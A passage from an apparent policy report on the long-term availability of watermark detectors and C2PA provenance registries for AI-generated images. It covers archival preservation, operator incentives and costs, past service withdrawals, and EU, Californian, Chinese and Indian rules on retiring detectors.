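The revocation had little effect on the tools people used. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that validation tools didn't check for revocation by default, so Horshack's images continued to pass. They failed when he forced the tools to check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that two conforming validators also didn't report the revocation. It dates the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel described the images as failing the forced checks in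 September. Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages.

By 2036 it may be even harder to find out that these certificates were revoked. If the online service for checking them has closed, a validator that tries to check will get no reply, and C2PA's rules don't require it to reject the picture. An archive with Z6III pictures from those weeks should save evidence of the revocation as well as the files.

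The case also shows a drawback of storing revocation evidence in the manifest. Suppose a camera signs a false picture on 1 September, and the manifest includes a time-stamp and the issuer's answer that the certificate is good. If the issuer discovers a flaw two weeks later and revokes the certificate, the stored answer doesn't change. C2PA allows the validator to accept that answer without going online, so evidence meant to keep honest signatures valid can also keep the false picture's signature valid.

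Nikon hadn't restored the service almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### What archives can do

Libraries have started to plan for credentials in their collections. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask how an archivist who receives a photojournalist's pictures can verify that nobody used AI to distort what happened. In their call to action, which came out of a group led by the Library of Congress, they urge libraries, archives and museums to invest in research, work together, share their results quickly, and press the industry for open provenance data that doesn't depend on one vendor.

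They also describe PREMIS, a standard that grew out of a library working group in the early 2000s. Archives use it to record where a digital file came from and what has happened to it since, such as a conversion to a new format. An archive could record the validation of a manifest in the same way.

Suppose a library receives the flood picture in January 2027, about six weeks before the certificate expires. It should validate the manifest immediately, while the issuer's services are still running, and store the full results rather than just "valid". It should also save the evidence used, including both trust lists, the issuer's answer about whether the certificate had been revoked, and the validator. C2PA lets software record which trust list it used to check an earlier manifest, but the record contains only the list's web address, which could stop working.

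If the manifest has no time-stamp or response to a revocation check, the library can add them in an update manifest, an extra signed record that doesn't change the picture's hash. It has to do this before 1 March 2027, because a later time-stamp can't prove that the maker signed while the certificate was valid. The library should also keep an untouched copy of the file.

A second revocation check a few months later would be sensible, in case the issuer discovers a problem like Nikon's. If the issuer publishes a complete list of revoked certificates, the library should save that too. C2PA tells signers not to use such lists because they can be large, but one list could save an archive thousands of separate queries.

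The library also needs to renew its time-stamps before their algorithms become unsafe, because after that an old time-stamp could be a forgery. Suppose cryptographers warn in 2033 that the old signatures will soon be easy to forge. The library computes a hash of the picture, its manifest and the saved evidence, and gets a new time-stamp for that hash from an issuer that uses a stronger algorithm. In 2036 the historian can see that the old time-stamp already existed in 2033, when nobody could yet forge it, so she can still rely on it for the 2026 date.

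Renewal needn't be expensive, because the library can put the hashes of a million files in one list and get a single time-stamp for the list, as long as it keeps the list.

A standard C2PA validator wouldn't apply the historian's reasoning, however. If it rejected the 2026 time-stamp and found only one from 2033 for the same signature, it would treat the certificate as expired. The library therefore has to keep the renewals in its own records, or add a new update manifest under its own signature every few years. C2PA lets a validator that trusts an earlier check skip the old signature checks and confirm only that the original manifest hasn't changed. The historian would then be trusting the library's claim that the signature was valid in 2027. That may be the best evidence left for many pictures, and a library is more likely than most software companies to still be around to confirm it.

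Archives convert files to newer formats so that people can still open them, and any conversion breaks the match with the manifest's hash. An archive can show readers a converted copy, but it has to keep the original bytes for as long as it wants anyone to be able to check the signature.

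## What an operator gains and loses by keeping a lookup running

The companies that run most registries and detectors mark pictures for reasons other than preservation, and those reasons are strongest while the product is on sale. A library, by contrast, saves old files and time-stamps because preservation is its job.

### Who pays and who needs the answer

Marking AI content helps a company sell its product legally. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to watermark the text and images its Claude models produce, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, says European Union rules forced the company to do it.

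Firms that sell marking tools cite the same rules in their sales pitches. In Digimarc's webinar *Beyond the spec*, Dom Guinard of SSL.com, a certificate issuer, said that the EU timeline was "pretty tight" and that C2PA was a great way to meet it. SSL.com also gives small firms one free certificate and free time-stamps, presumably hoping they will become paying customers.

Today's detector users also have immediate needs. In April 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched a detector for the watermark in its Titan images and recommended it to content creators, news organisations, risk analysts and fraud teams (AWS, 2024).

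An answer in ten years would mostly help people other than the operator. A court may need to know whether a picture in an old case file came from a generator, and the historian wants to know about her flood. A journalist may be looking into a candidate's past. Someone whose face appears in a fake from 2026 may have to disprove it when it resurfaces in 2036. None of them pays the operator, and most couldn't have paid in 2026 because they didn't know they would need the lookup, and the person in the fake may not have known that the picture existed.

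The publisher that pays for a DOI also gains when a reader follows the link. The maker of an image generator gains little when a historian identifies one of its old pictures, and it could be embarrassed if the picture was part of a fraud. There is no sign that any company has closed a detector to avoid such embarrassment. But old lookups will bring in no income to help a manager justify the detector's budget in 2033.

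### The continuing costs

Hosting is probably one of the smaller costs. Digimarc (2026), which sells watermarking by subscription, spent about $417,000 directly on providing its subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, and they brought in $3.7 million. That quarter it also spent $3.7 million on research and engineering and $2.4 million on sales and marketing. The $417,000 covers all its subscription products, including those for retailers, so image lookups alone must cost less. A service that only answered lookups for existing watermarks could therefore run on a small part of its builder's budget.

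The software around a detector also becomes outdated. AWS's documentation page *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* recommends that programmers uninstall the latest version of Amazon's software kit before using the detector, because the latest kits don't include it. Somebody has to keep such instructions correct, help people who can't follow them, and rewrite the connection to the detector when the old kit stops working.

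Security problems can be expensive at any time. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon promised a fix when it revoked its camera certificates. Almost a year after the suspension, the service was still closed. Nikon sells cameras and can afford to repair a feature for them, but a company that earned nothing from an old registry might prefer to shut it down after a break-in.

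An operator that keeps a detector running risks liability for its wrong answers. A false match could lose a photographer a job, and a missed watermark could help a fake pass as evidence. Misses become more likely as people copy and edit a picture, and AWS warns that its detector may be less accurate on modified images. The operator can disclaim responsibility in its terms, but closing the detector more reliably prevents wrong answers.

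Registries also have to deal with privacy. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who gave her name, email address and country when she installed production software that supports C2PA. She later wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the provenance record could reveal who she is. For as long as a registry keeps records like hers, it has to handle deletion requests, as Adobe does, and might receive legal demands for people's names. Privacy is also a respectable reason to delete the records, and an operator that wanted to save money could cite it sincerely.

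A presence-only detector avoids most of the privacy work because it needs no records of the files it marked. It still has the other costs, which don't fall much when old lookups become rare.

### Three kinds of operator

A detector costs a large AI company very little, but the product it supports may not last. Amazon's detector reads the watermarks of two image generators, Titan and Nova Canvas. Amazon scheduled version 2 of Titan to close on 30 June 2026 and Nova Canvas on 30 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. If Amazon kept to those dates, and no newer generator uses the same watermark, the detector is now useful only for pictures from generators that Amazon no longer offers to the public. It can no longer help sell those generators, so how long Amazon keeps it running will be a good test of the incentive argument.

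In late August, two months after Titan's scheduled end, the documentation still listed the detector. This is only weak evidence that Amazon intends to keep the detector, because the same page still described the Titan generator as available and may be out of date. Amazon promises to keep each model for at least 12 months after launch and to list it as "legacy" for at least six months before closing it, but these rules don't mention detectors. Amazon calls the detector a preview that is "subject to change" in the documentation, although its 2024 launch notice described the detector as generally available.

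A watermark vendor has a stronger commercial reason to keep its lookups working, since its customers pay for them, but it can run out of money. Digimarc's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its commercial subscriptions, fell from $15.9 million to $11.6 million in the year to June 2026. Two contracts accounted for $5.7 million of lost revenue, more than a third of the earlier total, and gains from other contracts offset $1.5 million of that loss.

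Most of Digimarc's $12.1 million loss for the quarter was accounting charges that used no cash, including $5.4 million for share awards to the former chief executive, so the loss makes its position look worse than it is. Its operations and investments used about $1 million in cash that quarter, leaving $8.8 million in cash and securities. At that rate the money would last a little over two years, or about 18 months at the average rate for the first half of 2026. New contracts, further cuts or new investors could extend this.

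Even if Digimarc prospers, it may focus on something other than pictures. In the results announcement, chief executive Paul Carreiro said he saw early signs of success with retailers and makers of packaged consumer goods. He also said that a group of central banks had trusted the company's anti-counterfeiting technology for more than 25 years. The central banks need to deter counterfeiting every year and have budgets to pay for it, but nobody with a comparable budget needs the answer the historian wants from the lookup.

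A non-profit or public body can make keeping old lookups running part of its mandate, without having to profit from them. Its income may be no safer than a company's, as the many dead university repositories suggest. It can also depend on the same companies whose closures it is supposed to guard against. C2PA is a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, but generator makers, camera makers and media platforms make up much of its membership. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had moved up from general member to its steering committee, which gives another large company a stake in the standard. Several large members could still withdraw at once if they lost interest in provenance.

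| | Large AI company | Subscription vendor | Non-profit or public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, from its other income | Customers who mark their files now | Members, donors or taxpayers |
| Main reason to continue | Current products, the law and reputation | Customers would leave | Its mandate |
| Likely cause of closure | A retired product or new priorities | Lost contracts or a new owner | A budget cut or the end of a grant |
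| Who would object if only old lookups failed | Journalists and researchers, if they noticed | Customers with old files | Its own board or funders, as well as users |

### What the closure rate implies

Nobody knows how often watermark services will close, so any calculation is illustrative. The table extends the earlier example of a 5% yearly chance of closure to other rates and longer periods.

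| Yearly chance of closure | Still running after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Half have closed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 69 years |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 34 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 14 years |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% | 7 years |

The 2% row is close to the corrected closure rate for European repositories. A start-up with one product is probably nearer the bottom row.

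Some operators are more likely to close their services than others, so an average closure rate can be misleading. Suppose half of all services have a 1% chance of closing each year and the other half have a 9% chance. The average is again 5%, but about 65% of the services would last ten years and 40% would last thirty. If every service had a 5% chance, only 21% would last thirty years. More than nine in ten of the services left after thirty years would be from the safer half. The choice of operator therefore matters a great deal when choosing a watermark for pictures that must still be checkable in 2056.

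The yearly chance isn't constant either. It probably jumps when the company retires a product, changes owner or replaces its chief executive.

### What it would cost to pay in advance

An endowment would free a lookup from yearly budget decisions. Suppose a small service costs $200,000 a year, enough for perhaps one engineer and some hosting, and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. To pay this cost forever without shrinking, the fund needs

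$200,000 / 0.03 ≈ $6.7 million.

This is about three quarters of the cash and securities that Digimarc had in June 2026. Google could pay it without noticing.

The sum is enough only if costs rise no faster than inflation. Engineers' pay may rise faster, and a detector that must support more generations of a watermark needs more work each year. If costs rise at a rate g above inflation and the fund's real return is r, the endowment must equal the first year's cost divided by (r − g). As g approaches r, the required sum grows without limit.

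| Yearly change in costs, after inflation | Fund needed to pay forever | Fund needed to pay for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2% | $4 million | $3.1 million |
| No change | $6.7 million | $3.9 million |
| Rises by 1% | $10 million | $4.4 million |
| Rises by 2% | $20 million | $5.1 million |
| Rises by 3% | No sum is enough | $5.8 million |

The cost of running a service forever is almost impossible to estimate, because a difference of one percentage point can double it. Running the service for thirty years costs between $3 million and $6 million under every assumption in the table. An operator could honestly promise thirty years and let its successors decide about the next thirty. Cheaper storage and computing might lower the cost, though they would have little effect on the engineer's salary.

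The number of items a service covers matters more than any of these assumptions. A $6.7 million endowment comes to $67 a picture for a registry of 100,000 pictures, which few photographers would pay, but only 67 cents a picture for a registry of ten million. Google's detector must cost far more than $200,000 a year to run, but even at $20 million a year, a permanent endowment would come to less than half a cent for each of the 180 billion items Google has marked.

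### Two services that Google and OpenAI withdrew

Google's link shortener, goo.gl, was a resolver that turned long web addresses into short ones, and people who put its links in books and articles needed it to work for the long term. In 2018 Google stopped accepting new addresses but said it would keep the existing links working. In 2024 it announced that all the links would stop responding after 25 August 2025 (Chandel and Babu, 2024, *Google URL Shortener links will no longer be available*). Google explained that traffic had declined over the years and that more than 99% of the links had had no activity in the previous month.

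Google changed its mind on 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the deadline. It would now switch off only the links that had shown no activity in late 2024 and keep the rest. In *We’re updating our plans for goo.gl links* (2025), Google acknowledged that people had embedded the links in countless documents, videos and posts.

The comparison with a watermark service is imperfect. Google has more reason to keep SynthID's detector than it had to keep the shortener, because the shortener was a free convenience, while SynthID supports products that Google sells and helps Google comply with the law. Losing a short link also does less damage if another copy of the document gives the full address.

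Watermarks are more vulnerable than goo.gl links in another respect, because they are invisible. People could see the links in their documents and complain before the deadline, but most owners of marked pictures wouldn't know that they were about to lose anything.

OpenAI withdrew its public classifier for AI-written text much sooner, on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launching it on 31 January. OpenAI cited the tool's "low rate of accuracy" in a note added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The classifier had recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

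This comparison is also imperfect, because the classifier judged the writing itself and didn't read a watermark. Nobody had marked text expecting the tool to read it later, and withdrawing the classifier probably spared some students a false accusation. The owner of a watermark detector that works well has no such reason to close it. Still, the case shows that a well-funded company may drop a public checking tool in under six months if the results disappoint it. OpenAI at least left the page online, with the date of the withdrawal and the reason for it.

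### Sales and restructurings since 2025

Clear cases of a watermark registry or detector closing for good in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. This is weak evidence that these services last, since most of them are very young. More than half the entries on C2PA's algorithm list date from 2026.

A sale can end a lookup even if the website stays open. In February 2026, TruthScan (2026), which sells AI-image detection, announced that it had bought the detection site imagedetector.com. The site would keep its name but use only TruthScan's technology. Imagedetector.com did not read watermarks, so its users may have lost nothing and may even have got better results. But if the buyer of a watermark detector replaced the decoder in the same way, the site could no longer read the old marks.

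Digimarc has reorganised without being sold. In its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), it asked shareholders to approve a merger that would put the business under a new holding company. This is probably a formality for customers, but anyone who relies on a vendor's promise about old lookups should check which legal entity made it and whether it survives a restructuring.

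### Why large companies may keep going

The incentive argument may be too pessimistic about large companies, because a detector maintained for new content can also keep old lookups working. Google's detector has to read the watermarks on new pictures. If pictures from 2026 carry the same generation of watermark, the detector reads those too without extra development. Removing detection altogether would also require Google to change several products and would disappoint the other companies that use its watermark.

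The number of products that use Content Credentials is also growing. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members and cites Google's Pixel 10 phone, a Sony video camera and an Adobe service for large organisations. It says regulation sped up adoption but did not create the initiative's mission. If that is right, the companies would have reasons to continue even if the rules weakened. The article anticipates "systems designed to endure" but doesn't say who would pay for old lookups or what would happen to them after a closure.

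A presence-only detector also costs little per item it covers. A registry that kept a 50-kilobyte record for each of Google's 180 billion items would need about nine million gigabytes of storage, plus backups. SynthID's detector needs no such records, and its costs depend on how many files people check. A company could keep an old decoder available for occasional requests very cheaply.

An operator also risks its reputation by closing a lookup. Google presents SynthID as a way to help the public recognise AI-generated content, so closing the detector would attract criticism, particularly shortly before an election or during a scandal over a fake. The goo.gl reversal suggests that Google listens to complaints, at least when keeping the service is easy. A company that is legally required to provide a detector can't close it just because few people use it.

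These are strong reasons to expect Google to keep some SynthID detector running for many years, but weaker reasons to expect the detector to keep reading every old version of the watermark, since customers who check new pictures don't need the old versions.

An operator may also shut down a lookup that costs little to run. Redirecting a link is about the cheapest kind of lookup, yet Google planned to switch off all of goo.gl, citing falling traffic. Each old system also needs engineers who can understand and fix it, and a company may prefer to give them other work even if the hosting bill is small.

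### When people want to check

If nearly everyone who checks a picture does so within days of seeing it online, a lookup that lasts a few years will answer most of the checks people make. The available examples fit this. In Digimarc's webinar, its technology chief, Tony Rodriguez, described a project for the US State Department, which was using Facebook to reach people in another country. Other people were posting fake or altered versions of its pictures, so Digimarc helped watermark the genuine ones and set up a web page where anyone could submit a picture to learn whether it was genuine or altered. People who saw such a picture on Facebook needed the answer that day.

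No operator appears to publish how old files are when people check them. The closest public data is the goo.gl figure, which suggests that old identifiers get little use. But a link with no visitors last month may still have one next year. Suppose every link had a 1% chance of being used in any month, which would leave about 99% idle each month. About 97% of the links would go unused for three months. If Google then switched those off, about 70% of them would otherwise have had at least one visitor in the next ten years.

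Actual traffic is much less even than that. A few popular links probably got most of the visits, and many others would never have been visited again, so 70% is too high. Still, the calculation shows why recent use is a poor guide to which records a historian will want. A registry that adopted Google's rule would keep the records of famous pictures, which many people have already checked and written about, and delete those of obscure pictures, for which it might be the only source.

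SynthID's usage figures are also a poor guide to long-term demand. They imply that people check at most about one in every 500 new items, but the watermark was introduced in 2023, so nobody can yet have checked for a ten-year-old mark.

Even if only a small share of checks involved old pictures, there could be many of them. If Google's tools still handled about a million checks a day in 2036, and one in a thousand concerned a picture from 2026, that would be about a thousand a day. Some would matter much more than a typical check of a new picture, for instance if a conviction depended on whether a photograph was genuine.

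Registries could measure this demand with little effort. The manifests they return often contain a time-stamp, so Adobe, for example, could publish the ages of recovered credentials without revealing who asked or which pictures they checked. Google would find this harder because a presence-only watermark contains no date, but it could count how often its detector finds each generation of the watermark.

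## What the rules require when a service closes

An operator may be legally required to keep an old lookup service available even if the service earns nothing. Most of the new laws on marking AI content regulate the mark in much more detail than the service that reads it. The main exception is a voluntary European code of practice, which has a clause on retiring detectors.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

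Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's marking rule, also requires providers to make their output detectable as AI-generated. It doesn't specify how long the output must stay detectable or what should happen to the means of detection when a company closes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns this short duty into detailed commitments. Signatories must meet the measures worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough.

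On 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon and Digimarc were not listed. Of the six operators with a resolver on C2PA's algorithm list, only Trufo appeared under the same name on both lists.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, gives most of the European dates below.

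| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 and California's AI Transparency Act start to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Extra time ends for AI systems that were on the EU market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California's rules extend to platforms that host generative AI systems |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories must have a way to direct people or software to the right detector |
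| By mid-2028 | The EU's AI Office is due to review the Code, as it must at least every two years |

### Replacing a detector or handing it over

Under sub-measure 2.1.4 of the Code, a signatory may retire a detection solution if it provides another that works at least as well and still detects content marked earlier. If a signatory developed its own solution and stops providing it without a replacement "for any reason (e.g., business closure)", it must make it available to the market surveillance authorities, which enforce these rules. The authorities can then check the signatory's old content "where necessary", subject to confidentiality and security safeguards.

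The replacement rule has no end date. If Google were still a signatory in 2032 and dropped its 2026 image decoder while keeping its portal open, it would probably break this rule. Google might argue that it had updated its detection solution rather than retired it, since a solution can consist of several detection mechanisms. An authority would be unlikely to accept this argument, because under that reading the rule would prevent almost nothing.

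A company could more plausibly dispute what "the same or better detection capabilities" means. Suppose an old detector finds 95% of all marks, and its replacement finds 99% of recent marks but only 80% of those from 2026. If 95% of the marked files that people check are recent, the new detector's overall rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 98%.

The company could call this an improvement, even though the new detector misses four times as many of the old marks. An authority would notice the extra misses only if it had separate test results for each generation of the watermark.

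In the clause's first draft, which an Italian legal website published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the handover applied only when a signatory went out of business, and there was no replacement rule. The final version covers any reason for stopping, but unlike the draft, it applies only to a detector that the signatory developed itself. The purpose also became weaker, changing from ensuring that old content "remains detectable" to letting authorities detect it where necessary.

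It is unclear whether a healthy company may simply switch its detector off. The replacement rule suggests it may not. But the handover rule covers stopping for any reason, so a company that wanted to save money could give its detector to the authorities and claim to have followed the Code. The more sensible reading is that the handover limits the damage after a closure and doesn't excuse a company that could have provided a replacement.

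### What the historian could get from an authority

If the company that made the flood picture signed the Code, built its own detector and handed it over in 2031, somebody could still read the mark in 2036. The handover should cover the picture even though it dates from June 2026, before the marking duty began, because the company's old content is included without a date limit.

The historian couldn't use the detector herself, however, because after a handover the clause gives access only to the authorities. While a detector is running, signatories must give researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and several other groups free access to it. She could ask an authority to run the check, but the clause doesn't require it to answer her or to keep the detector working, though a court would probably have more success with the same request.

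What the authority receives may depend on how the company provided detection. The Code allows three forms.

| Form of detection | What the authority would need | Who could check a picture after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Public specification | A copy of the specification | Anyone with a copy |
| Software | The software and any separate keys or settings | The authority, and anyone who had saved a working copy |
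| Cloud service | The decoder, keys, thresholds and instructions for running them elsewhere | The authority, if it could get the detector running |

A company running a cloud service could claim that a login made the solution "available", but the login would stop working when the servers did. The clause doesn't mention source code, keys or documentation, or specify which country's authority should hold them. Copies in several countries would protect against loss but make a leak more likely. Old decoders can also give different results on new hardware, so the authority would need engineers to test and maintain them.

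### Insolvent companies and companies that leave the Code

An insolvent company may be unable to comply. Its duty to hand over the detector begins when it stops providing the service, and by then its engineers may have left and its cloud provider may have cut it off for unpaid bills. Whoever winds up the company has to raise money for its creditors, and a secret decoder may sell for more if nobody else has a copy. A fine would do little to deter a company with no money left.

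Crossref avoids much of this problem by getting publishers' agreement in advance, and EU law requires certain certificate issuers to plan for their own closure. The Code doesn't require a signatory to deposit a copy of its detector or test a handover before it gets into trouble. An authority can demand access to a signatory's detector and documentation if it gives reasons and needs them for its work. It could use this power when a company first gets into trouble, but access doesn't necessarily include a copy of the detector that will run without the company.

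A company can also leave the Code before it closes its detector. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), this takes only a letter from an executive as senior as the original signer. The page lists no notice period or duties after leaving, unlike Crossref's terms for former members.

The company would still have to comply with Article 50(2), but it is unclear whether this includes keeping old marks readable. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Code describes its mandatory measures, including the retirement clause, as necessary for a signatory's compliance with Article 50. If both statements are right, the Act must already require companies to provide for old marks, whether or not they have signed the Code.

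A company could reply that the Act doesn't mention old content, and that a business with no AI system on the market no longer produces anything to mark. This defence seems strong, at least for a company that has closed completely. Article 50 has applied for only four months, so the courts have had little time to consider the question.

### Third-party detectors and registries

The Code lets signatories use a detector that another company built. The maker of a small image generator might rely on a watermark vendor. If the vendor closed, the maker would remain responsible for detection and would have to find a replacement. But without the vendor's decoder, it couldn't read the old marks or hand the decoder over. The vendor would have a duty under the clause only if it had also signed the Code. Vendors can sign, and Trufo has.

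*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as SynthID partners. Of these, only OpenAI was on the November list of signatories. Google built the detector and has signed the code, so it would have to hand the detector over if it stopped providing it without a replacement. The stated purpose is to detect content from the signatory's own AI system, which wouldn't include Kakao's pictures. The same decoder would probably read them too, but the authority might also need the table that links the codes in the watermark to the companies.

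The clause fits registries of manifests even less well. The Code defines a detection mechanism as a means of detecting watermarks or verifying signed metadata. A company could therefore keep the decoder for an identifier watermark, delete the registry, and argue that its detection solution still worked. That argument would be reasonable if the company watermarked only AI-generated pictures, because the mark alone would show that the flood picture was artificial, and the historian would lose only the picture's date and editing history.

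The argument is much weaker if the same watermark also appears on real photographs, as TrustMark does. The number in the watermark then doesn't indicate whether AI was involved, so deleting the registry removes the ability to detect AI content, and the replacement rule should apply. But Article 50 wouldn't cover a registry that held only records of real photographs, whatever happened to its operator.

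### Guidance so far

The Commission has also issued guidelines on Article 50. It announced on its questions-and-answers page that they would cover who is subject to the rules, the main concepts and exemptions, how the duties apply in practice, and how companies can demonstrate compliance. The last two topics are broad enough to include the retirement of detectors, but the Commission didn't list it. The guidelines are non-binding (Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

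The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply only after formal adoption, once every language version is available. On 5 November, their download page offered 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing.

Signatories may be better placed to fill the gaps. The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026 to share good practice and give feedback on the Code's measures. Its list of signatories, updated in mid-November, still describes the launch as upcoming and includes no results. The task forces could usefully agree on what a handover must contain, which authority should receive it, and how that authority would test it.

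### Free checks and signed results

The Code gives archives a good chance to prepare before a detector closes. Signatories must offer detection for free, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run. Every signatory must still give free, unlimited access to certain groups, including the media, independent researchers, and educational and research institutions. The Code doesn't name libraries, but a university library should qualify.

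The Code encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, but it requires free, unlimited access for these groups. That is hard to reconcile with the daily limits and bulk-check ban on Google's portal, which Google said in October was the only way to use the detector. Google may have opened a separate route for these groups since then. If it hasn't, a university library could now cite the Code and ask for one. However, signatories may restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.

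The Code also requires signatories to let people download a digitally signed copy of a detection result. The copy must include a hash of the file, a web address or other identifier for the detector, and a time-stamp. A library could check its pictures in 2027 and store the signed results, and the historian could verify the signatures in 2036 without the detector. If each result took five kilobytes, the results for ten million pictures would take 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

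A signed result proves what the detector reported but not that the report was correct. The Code doesn't require a signed result to include the decoder's version or error rate, so the library should record these separately if the operator publishes them. The library should also save the operator's signing certificate and get an independent time-stamp, because the certificate will expire.

The hash ties the result to one exact file. The library could also store an ISCC fingerprint of the picture with the result, to help people who later find a smaller copy. The historian could then match her copy to the library's and read the result for the library's copy. The two copies might still differ in small details, but she would have good evidence that the flood picture came from a generator.

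### Finding the right detector after a closure

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the detector for a given mark, using one or more of four options.

| Option | How it works | What remains if one operator closes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access method | Software sends queries in a common format to the relevant detectors | The other detectors, which can't read the closed operator's marks |
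| Public signpost | A readable mark in the content shows which detector to use | The signpost, which may still identify the operator |
| Shared detector | A group of signatories provides one detector for all their marks | The shared detector, if the group has the closed company's decoder |
| Comparable alternative | Another method that makes detectors work together equally well | Depends on the design |

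The shared detector offers the most protection if one small company closes, because the other companies have their own reasons to keep it running. Google's portal is similar, but to qualify it would have to be open to any other signatory that wanted to join, including small companies. A signpost offers less protection but needs no agreement between competitors. With one, the historian would at least know whose detector to ask an authority about.

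The Code doesn't require any of these systems to list closed detectors. A routing service could drop a detector that stopped responding, and the user would see "no watermark found" from the remaining detectors. It would take little effort to keep the closed detector on the list, with the date it closed and the authority that received it.

### Rules that require deletion

A long-lived registry has to keep records, but the Code limits how long signatories may keep some of them. Fingerprint databases and logs of generated content are optional. A signatory that uses them must set limited retention periods and give users control over what it stores and for how long. It must delete logs that contain output as soon as they have served their purpose.

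A registry's purpose is to show where pictures came from, and the historian still needs that information in 2036. An operator could therefore argue that the purpose lasts as long as the pictures circulate. But a "limited" period can hardly mean forever, and users who control retention may choose a short one. A company that wanted to close an expensive registry could also cite these rules, and the retirement clause has no provision for which takes priority.

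The operator could reduce the conflict by deleting the sensitive data (the stored picture and any account details) after a few months and keeping only the fingerprint, the generator's name and the date for decades. Some users would still object, because anyone with a copy of a private picture could use the fingerprint to confirm that a particular company's system had made it. For most pictures, though, the shorter record would give the historian what she needs with little loss of privacy.

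The rules are stricter for files that people upload to a detector. The operator must delete each file immediately after the check, although it may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Google keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, which may fall under this exception. Deleting the files doesn't affect later checks, because the detector can read a mark without earlier uploads.

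### California, China and India

Laws outside the EU differ in what they require of the mark and the lookup service, but none has an equivalent of the Code's retirement clause.

| Rules | Must the mark be permanent? | Must the public have a working lookup? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No, but it must be robust where technically feasible | Output must be detectable, but the Act doesn't prescribe a service | No stated period |
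| EU Code | No, but it must survive routine changes where feasible | Yes, with exceptions for text and closed systems | No end date, but a handover may end public access |
| California | Yes, or extremely hard to remove, where feasible | Yes, for images, video and audio | Apparently only while the generator has enough users |
| China | No, but the rules ban malicious removal | No, though platforms must check for labels | No stated period |
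| India | Yes, where feasible | No | No stated period |

California's law comes closest to the European Code. It applies to publicly accessible generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). These services must provide a free public detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate. As far as feasible, the disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and the provider's tool must be able to detect it (Mayer Brown (2025)).

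The provider can put this information in the file or link to a "permanent internet website". Such a website would be a resolver, but the law doesn't define "permanent" or require anyone to maintain the site after the provider closes. The law also requires a unique identifier, but not a public registry where people can look it up.

The law is more demanding about the mark itself. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the optional visible label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The same standard applies to the hidden disclosure. (The Act calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure", which has nothing to do with a C2PA manifest.)

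The detection tool, by contrast, may last only as long as the generator stays popular. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the duty to provide the tool applies to a company whose system "has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users". A company that closes its only large generator, or loses most of its users, seems to no longer be covered. It could then close the tool, even though the marks it added were supposed to be permanent.

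The Act sets a penalty of $5,000 for each violation and counts every day separately, so closing the tool while the duty lasts could cost about $1.8 million a year, roughly nine times the yearly cost of the small service in the endowment example. These requirements may change. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering a rewrite of several of them when the Act took effect.

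China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, rely mainly on file metadata. A hidden label must state that AI generated the content and include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, fixes the format, so any compatible software can read the label without the provider's help. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the label.

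This makes the label easy to read after a closure, as long as it is still in the file. But the flood picture lost its metadata on a social network, and the measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. The content number would also be of little use without the provider's records. The measures set one retention period, which applies when a provider gives a user content without a visible label at the user's request. The provider must keep a log of this for at least six months.

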